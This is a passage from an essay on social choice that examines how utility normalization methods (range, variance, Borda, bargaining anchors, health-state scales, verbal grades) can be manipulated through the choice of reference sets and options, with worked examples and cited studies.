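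The same thing could happen with people. If engineers find that the dam above Hugo's house is unsafe, some choices could matter a hundred times more to him than anything in the reference set, and he would outweigh many of his neighbors. Remeasuring his spread would restore equal influence, but it would also give somebody a chance to change the set. In this case the fixed weights may be right, because a person whose house might wash away arguably should have more say about the dam. It is harder to defend giving one moral theory nearly all the influence because of a discovery about the size of the universe.

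### Utilities without a best or worst

Range normalization needs a best and a worst option, and a large enough reference set may contain neither. MacAskill and colleagues note that on the total view in population ethics, adding another happy person always improves a world. They argue that variance normalization has an advantage here because it can handle many such theories, as long as extreme values become rare quickly enough.

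For example, suppose half the reference set is worth 1 to someone, a quarter is worth 2, an eighth is worth 3, and so on forever. This person has no best option, but the variance is 2. If the values were 2, 4, 8 and so on, each level would add 1 to the average, so neither the average nor the variance would be finite, and variance normalization would fail too. A group can avoid the problem by using a finite list, as Karni and Weymark do. The group then has to decide where the list ends, and under range normalization only the most extreme entries matter.

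### What people can report

Nobody can assign a utility to everything that might ever happen. Range normalization requires the least from people, since each person only has to identify their best and worst outcomes in the set and compare the options on the menu with lotteries between those two. Variance normalization depends on the whole set, but a random sample can be enough. If someone's utilities follow a normal distribution, valuing 100 randomly chosen options would typically give their standard deviation to within about 7%, and 200 options to within 5%. Sampling doesn't work well for the range, because a sample will usually miss the rare extremes that determine it. A group could also tie everyone's scale to a few named options, or anchors, instead of using the larger set.

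MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalization, partly because of these practical difficulties and partly because they think narrow methods can deal better with theories that leave some options incomparable. However, MacAskill and Ord also wrote the case for broad normalization with Cotton-Barratt.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that narrow methods have a drawback. In one example, a manager divides his credence between three moral views about whom to hire. The Borda rule favors applicant C when all three applicants are available, but it favors B if applicant A drops out. They give two reasons not to worry much about such reversals. Drawing on work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, they doubt that someone could exploit the manager's inconsistent choices across menus through trades that leave him worse off. They also argue that tactical voting is not a concern, because moral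 theories are not agents and can't misrepresent what they recommend.

The second reason does not apply to groups of people. Moral theories can't propose or withdraw options either, but a member of a hiring committee who prefers B could persuade A not to apply. So the case for narrow normalization may be reasonable for one person with several moral views but weak for a committee.

### Clones inside the reference set

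Fixing the reference set prevents clones on the menu from affecting the result, but under variance normalization, clones in the reference set still affect it. MacAskill and colleagues show this with two moral theories and four options.

| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a variance of 54. If we describe D as two options that differ in no morally relevant way, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory's weight falls by about 5% relative to the first, although only the description has changed.

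MacAskill and colleagues propose to solve this with a measure, which assigns each option a share of the whole set so that the shares add up to one. When we split an option in two, we also split its share. If A, B, C and D each have a share of 1/4, the two versions of D can get 1/8 each, or any other shares that add up to 1/4, and both variances stay at 54.

The same repair works for the Borda rule. In another of their examples, Sophie sees a runaway train and can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts it toward one person, or push a man in front of it. Given her credences in three moral theories, flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 50 points to 40. If flicking it to the left and flicking it to the right count as two options, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50. If each of the three original options gets a third of the measure, and the two ways of flicking the switch share one third, flicking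 it wins again.

But this only helps if there is a sensible way to choose the shares. The philosopher Christian Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep the Borda rule from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. For example, we could give each option a share that reflects how likely Sophie is to choose it. But a higher railing on the bridge would make her less likely to push the man, which would change the scores of the other two options. We could instead count the physical ways of carrying out each option, but then the scores would depend on whether the switch was a button or a dial.

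Tarsney's objection concerns the Borda rule, but it also applies to variance normalization, which uses the same kind of measure. The objection seems less serious for a group that only wants to give its members equal influence over the decisions it expects to face. The likelihood of each decision is relevant to that aim, so the group can base its measure on it. The objection is stronger against anyone who thinks the weights show how moral theories or people really compare, since the height of a railing doesn't affect how they compare.

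### Who sets the reference set, and when?

Because someone has to choose the reference set, a group may want rules for choosing it. Nobody appears to have tested such rules on a group that normalizes utilities, so the argument for them is based on how the weights work.

| Safeguard | Who determines the set | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance commitment | the group, or a body it appoints | before anyone knows the issues | a permanent opponent is easy to target |
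| Random draw | chance, from a pool that members fill | after the pool closes | members can flood the pool |
| Publication | whoever would choose it anyway | before the group decides | exposes a biased set but does not correct it |
| Testing several sets | several people or factions | before anyone sees the totals | the sets may disagree |

A group that commits to a reference set in advance will sometimes need to revise it, for instance when new members join. The group could make revisions on a fixed schedule and apply each one only to issues that nobody has raised yet. Otherwise, someone could ask for a revision whenever the current weights were about to produce a result they disliked.

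Random draws make it harder to plant a particular outcome. If the group draws 50 options from a pool of 1,000, any single option has a 5% chance of being drawn. But range normalization works poorly with a single draw. If ten options in the pool are disasters for Ben, there is a 40% chance that the draw includes at least one of them, so luck determines whether he keeps his full weight. The group could average his range over many draws, or use variance normalization, which varies less between draws when extreme options are rare but not too extreme. It could also limit how many options each member may add to the pool, so that nobody can fill it with the outcomes their opponents fear most.

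Publishing the reference set and everyone's utilities lets others remove entries one at a time and recalculate the result, as they could with losing options on a menu. Under range normalization, they only need to check each person's best and worst entries. Under variance normalization, a biased set is harder to spot because many entries can each have a small effect.

The group can also calculate the result with several reasonable reference sets. In Peitler and Schlag's monopolist example, the separate prices are \$20 for students and \$35 for adults. We can use the example's demand curves to calculate what share of buyers must be students for range normalization to favor separate prices.

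| Outcomes in the reference set | Students needed to favor separate prices |
|---|---|
| All prices from zero upward | 29% |
| Prices from zero to \$35 | 35% |
| Prices from \$20 to \$35 | 27% |
| Only the two policies on the menu | 50% |

If students make up 40% of the buyers, separate prices rank higher under all three of the larger sets, so it doesn't matter which of them is used. If students make up 31%, the second set gives a different result from the first and third.

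A group of two can skip the list of sets and report how far the weights can move before the winner changes. For Ana and Ben, the upper limit of 4/3 is so close to equal weights that a slightly lopsided reference set could defeat $y$.

When different reference sets lead to different choices, the group needs a way to decide. If it keeps the status quo, people who like the status quo have a reason to suggest an unusual set that leads to a different choice. Taking the median of each person's measured spreads across the sets would be safer, because one unusual set has little effect on the median when the others give similar spreads.

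## Would anchoring each scale to an ideal or a named option work better?

Since range normalization uses only each person's best and worst entries in the reference set, a group could skip the set and name two anchors directly. If $H_i$ is person $i$'s upper anchor and $L_i$ the lower one, the rescaled utility of an option $x$ is

$$\tilde u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x)-u_i(L_i)}{u_i(H_i)-u_i(L_i)}$$

and the person's effective weight is one divided by the gap between the anchors. A new option can change the weights only by moving an anchor, so the protection depends on where the anchors come from.

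### Ideals on and off the menu

The bargaining solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 sets the bottom of each person's scale at the result of failing to agree and the top at their ideal, which is the most they could get from any deal the others would accept. The solution moves everyone the same fraction of the way from no agreement to their ideal, and it maximizes that fraction instead of the sum of utilities.

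Ana and Ben value $x$ at 10 and 0, $y$ at 4 and 8, and $w$ at 0 and 10. Suppose having no agreement is worth 0 to both, and they can agree on a lottery. Both ideals are 10, and the solution is a 71% chance of $y$ and a 29% chance of $x$, which is worth 5.7 to each. If an option worth 12 to Ben and 0 to Ana is added, Ben's ideal rises to 12 and the chance of $y$ rises to 79%, so Ben's expected utility increases to 6.3 and Ana's falls to 5.3. The agreed lottery doesn't include the new option, and the old lottery is still available. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the two people's gains, gives $y$ an 83% chance with or without the new option.

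A higher ideal helps Ben here because the solution guarantees him a fraction of it. If the group added rescaled utilities instead, a higher ideal would lengthen his scale and reduce his weight. Options that are worse for Ben than no agreement don't count, as in Peitler and Schlag's version of bargaining. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* also describes this principle.

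A scale can be anchored to an imagined ideal that isn't one of the options. Some health surveys ask people to rate illnesses on a drawing of a thermometer. *Is there a case for using Visual Analogue Scale valuations* (Parkin and Devlin, 2004) describes a common version that runs from the worst imaginable state of health at 0 to the best imaginable at 100. Adding an illness to the survey doesn't change these labels, but nobody can check what a person is imagining, and imagining a better ideal reduces a person's influence. If Ana's ideal were worth 25 to her and Ben could imagine nothing better than $w$, her weight would be 40% of his, and $w$ would win.

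### A random choice among everyone's favorites

Stuart Armstrong's post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* keeps each person's favorite option as the upper anchor but chooses a different lower one. It measures how much a person would lose if the group picked one member at random and did whatever that member liked best. With $n$ people, and $f_j$ for person $j$'s favorite, the scale is

$$s_i = u_i(f_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_i(f_j)$$

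Armstrong again had one undecided agent in mind, but the formula works the same way for a group. It resembles the max-mean rule but averages only over people's favorites, so options that nobody would consider sensible and exact clones don't affect it.

For Ana, a random choice between $x$ and $w$ is worth 5, 5 less than her favorite, so her scale is 5. Ben's scale is also 5, so they have equal weight and $y$ wins. Adding $z$, worth 5 to Ana and −30 to Ben, changes nothing because it is nobody's favorite.

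But suppose we instead add $v$, worth 11 to Ana and −30 to Ben. It becomes Ana's favorite, so Ben now faces an even chance of $v$ or $w$, which is worth −10 to him. His scale rises to 20, while Ana's rises only to 5.5. Leaving out the subtracted constants, the totals are 1.82 for $x$, 1.13 for $y$, and 0.5 each for $w$ and $v$, so $x$ wins. It would win as long as $v$ was worth less than about −4.7 to Ben.

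Manipulation is now harder because the manipulator needs an option that somebody likes best. If $v$ were worth 9.99 to Ana, it would have no effect, but at 10.01 it would have nearly its full effect. Armstrong lists continuity among the method's good properties, but here a tiny change in Ana's utilities quadruples Ben's scale. A comment on the post raises a related worry, that people might name a slightly worse favorite to ruin other people's scales, though adding $v$ doesn't require anyone to be insincere.

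In a larger group, the result can change even if only a few people love the new option. Suppose there are a hundred people like Ana and a hundred like Ben, and everyone like Ben values $v$ at −30. If 16 of the people like Ana value $v$ at 11 and the other 84 value it at 5, $x$ overtakes $y$. If the people like Ben valued $v$ at −990, only one person like Ana would have to value it at 11.

The method also favors majorities twice, which Armstrong calls double counting. People who agree with most of the group lose little from a random member's choice, so they have short scales and large weights, and there are more of them. With 55 people like Ana and 45 like Ben, the scales are 4.5 and 5.5. Ana's side then has 1.49 times the combined weight of Ben's, compared with 1.22 times under range normalization, so $x$ wins, whereas range normalization would still choose $y$. Armstrong considers using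 square roots of the group shares to soften the effect, but finds that the obvious fixes cause problems with continuity. Armstrong is also unsure how serious the double counting is.

If someone values every member's favorite as highly as their own, their scale is zero and their weight infinite, so the group must choose one of that person's favorites. Armstrong notes that this set is still fairly large, since it includes every other member's favorite. A scale close to zero seems more worrying. If Ben valued $x$ at 9.9 and $w$ at 10, his scale would be 0.05, and his preferences about every other option would overwhelm Ana's.

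### Death and full health

Health economists use anchors that are the same for everybody. To compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, they count quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Researchers use surveys to place other health states on this scale. In the time trade-off method, someone who finds ten years in a given state as good as seven years of full health gives that state a value of 0.7. Researchers then average the values across people.

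Adding another state to the survey doesn't move either anchor. But shared anchors only work if everyone agrees on which anchor is better. If Ana and Ben's group set $x$ to 1 and $w$ to 0 for both of them, the formula would reverse Ben's preferences, and $x$ would win with the maximum of 2 points. Health economists mostly avoid this problem because most people prefer full health to death. But Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, warn that some people's choices between death and living in poor health don't fit the assumptions of common statistical methods, so these methods probably put the zero in the wrong place.

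A more basic difficulty is that the gap between death and full health matters more to some people than to others. Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, illustrates this with two friends. Compared with full health, Rachel thinks the worst state in the survey is twice as bad as death, and Ross thinks death is twice as bad as the worst state. With death at 0 and full health at 1, Rachel gives the worst state −1 and Ross gives it 0.5. The average is −0.25, so the state is rated worse than death, as Rachel believes, even though their views are mirror images and one might expect a tie.

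Rachel has more influence because the gap between full health and death, which sets the common scale, is small for her relative to how bad she thinks the worst state is. If she decided the worst state was 10% worse, the average would fall by 0.1, but the same change by Ross would lower it by only 0.025. In principle, this effect has no limit. Someone who thought death was only slightly worse than full health, compared with how bad the worst state would be, could outweigh many other people.

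In practice, the survey method sets a limit. Nobody would give up years of full health to gain years in a state they consider worse than death, so the ordinary trade-off question doesn't work for such states. An older method asked people to compare immediate death with $T$ years of full health followed by $10-T$ years in the bad state. If the two seem equally good, the state's value is

$$u = -\frac{T}{10-T}$$

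which is −39 when $T$ is nine years and nine months. Values this low appeared in an early Polish survey, and researchers at the time commonly squeezed all negative values into the interval from −1 to 0 by what Jakubczyk calls a rather arbitrary transformation. A newer method puts ten years of full health before ten years in the bad state and asks how many years of full health alone would be as good. The answer can't be less than zero, so no value can be lower than −1. The limit on Rachel's influence therefore comes from the number of years in the question. *Drop Dead* (2020), a report from the Office of Health Economics, notes that there is no agreement on how low the values should be allowed to go.

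Jakubczyk proposes rescaling each person's losses so that everyone has the same maximum loss, whether from death or the worst state of health, and then averaging them. Rachel's losses become 1 for the worst state and 0.5 for death, Ross's become 0.5 and 1, and the two outcomes tie. In a later Polish survey of 1,252 people, 63% considered the worst state worse than death. Rescaling raised the worst state's estimated value from about −0.42 to −0.25, or from −0.45 to −0.11 in a model that allowed for answers cut off at −1. This change would give treatments that prolong life higher priority.

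This is range normalization over states of health plus death, so the results again depend on which states are listed. Suppose the survey adds a new state that Rachel finds twice as bad as the old worst one, while Ross finds it no worse. Her losses for the old worst state and death shrink to 0.5 and 0.25, and Ross's stay at 0.5 and 1. The old worst state now has a value of 0.2 and is clearly better than death, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Under the usual method, its value would have stayed at −0.25. Jakubczyk acknowledges that the results depend on which states the survey describes, but takes that list as given. Fixed anchors prevent whoever writes the list from shifting the group's values in this way, but allow some people to influence those values much more than others. Equalizing people's influence makes the values depend on the list again.

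Replacing death with another anchor would not remove this conflict. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2024), in *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, question whether death has to be the zero point. A different zero might avoid negative values, but the distance between any two shared anchors will still be greater for some people than for others.

### Grades in words

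Another approach is to fix the meaning of every level on the scale. In Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's majority judgment, voters give each candidate a verbal grade, and the candidate with the best median grade wins. In *Election by Majority Judgment* (2011), they argue that a voter's grade for a candidate depends only on that candidate, and so "remains the same when candidates withdraw or enter". If they are right, adding a losing candidate can't change the order of the others. Hillinger argued the same for range voting.

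Balinski and Laraki don't claim that grades measure utility. They cite left-wing French voters who detested Jacques Chirac but were delighted when he crushed the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002. Their satisfaction with his victory depended on whom he beat, but their opinion of his merits didn't have to. This reply avoids the problem of units, but a group that wants to add up how much people stand to gain or lose can't simply substitute grades of merit.

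Balinski and Laraki tested their ballot in three precincts of Orsay, near Paris, during the 2007 presidential election. Voters judged how good a president each of twelve candidates would be, from "Excellent" to "to Reject". French schools use all of these grades except "to Reject", so voters already knew them. Voters rejected more than a third of the candidates on average, and a third of voters didn't single out a favorite. The trial showed that people could use the ballot, but since everyone graded the same twelve candidates, it couldn't show whether grades change when another candidate enters the race.

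### Do people rescale their own ratings?

The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts that ratings do depend on what else is on the list. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes a rating as a weighted average of two things. One is how far up the range an item lies, and the other is the share of items below it. For utilities, this gives roughly

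$$\text{rating}_i(x) = \alpha\,\frac{u_i(x)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i} + (1-\alpha)\,(\text{share of other options that } i \text{ likes less})$$

The first part is range normalization over the menu. The second replaces utility with rank, much as the standard method of training reward functions does. So extreme options and clones both affect the ratings of people who rate this way.

The results below assume that Ana and Ben rate options with this formula, weighting both parts equally ($\alpha = 0.5$), and that the group adds their ratings.

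| Option | Ana, without $z$ | Ben, without $z$ | Total | Ana, with $z$ | Ben, with $z$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| $y$ | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1.18 |
| $w$ | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $z$ | | | | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

Adding $z$ changes the winner from $y$ to $x$ because Ana and Ben have done the normalizing themselves, even though the group's formula contains no normalization.

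The health thermometer provides some evidence that people behave like this. In a 1997 experiment by Bleichrodt and Johannesson, which Parkin and Devlin review, the rating of a state of health depended on how many better and worse states were in the survey, even though the scale was supposed to have fixed ends. Two later studies removed such inconsistencies by adjusting the ratings with Parducci's theory. Parkin and Devlin conclude that the thermometer is still usable if researchers adjust the raw numbers first. But subtracting the rank part from the formula above leaves each option's position in the range, which still depends on the best and worst options the person had in mind.

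The clearest test with verbal grades comes from research on artificial voices. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with a large listening test in which people had rated 187 sources of speech, mostly computer systems, from "Very Bad" (1) to "Very Good" (5). They had 200 new listeners rate samples from only the best half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth of these sources. In the original test, nobody had given a 1 to any sample from the top 11 sources. When listeners heard only those sources, many samples got a 1, and the average score of the lowest-ranked of the 11 fell by 1.28 points.

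The listeners stretched their ratings only partly. High grades remained more common than low ones in the narrower tests, so people kept some sense of absolute quality. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original ranking of the source with the largest drop was unreliable, but the largest drops in the other three tests were still between 0.89 and 1.11 points. They also describe an earlier study in which three older systems were rated a full point lower when listeners heard them alongside modern ones. Fixed examples of good and bad sound do not fully prevent these shifts. In another experiment Cooper and Yamagishi discuss, ratings still changed with the mix of samples when the examples stayed the same.

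A group decision can depend on whether people's ratings stretch by different amounts. If removing bad voices lowers every listener's scores in the same way, the ranking of the remaining voices stays the same. Cooper and Yamagishi measured average scores, not each listener's weight, and listeners probably agree about a crackling voice more than voters agree about a politician. Their results show that verbal grades can depend on which options are listed, but they don't show that adding one divisive option would change a winner.

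People also compare options with what they know from experience. In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, range-frequency theory is the only theory considered that explains all the results on how satisfied people are with different salaries. The salaries people compare against seem to vary with their own full-time income. Because part of each person's reference set comes from experience, changing the list should shift their ratings less. It also means that people start with different scales, and adding raw ratings doesn't correct for those differences.

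Field trials of evaluative voting have changed the scale but apparently not the list of candidates. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2013) reports on a trial of four scales, including 0 to 2, −1 to 1 and 0 to 20, with 2,340 participants during the 2012 French presidential election. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) found that one can't convert grades from one scale to another simply by stretching the scale, partly because negative grades have a symbolic force that affects some candidates more than others.

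Verbal grades have a similar weakness. In *Do Grades Have Absolute Meaning?*, Delemazure, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) asked 1,955 people to grade French presidential candidates online, using scales with different numbers of grades. The number of grades significantly affected their distribution, and they reject the claim that grades have an absolute meaning. This is indirect evidence about the effect of changing the options, because a group that always uses the same six grades avoids this particular problem. A direct test would give two similar groups of voters the same grades and add a divisive candidate to one group's ballot.

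Until someone runs that test, a group that adds raw ratings could protect itself by locking in everyone's ratings before it accepts new proposals. In Ana and Ben's case, $y$ would keep its 1.10 points after $z$ was added and would still win. But this doesn't help if $z$ is on the list when people first rate the options.
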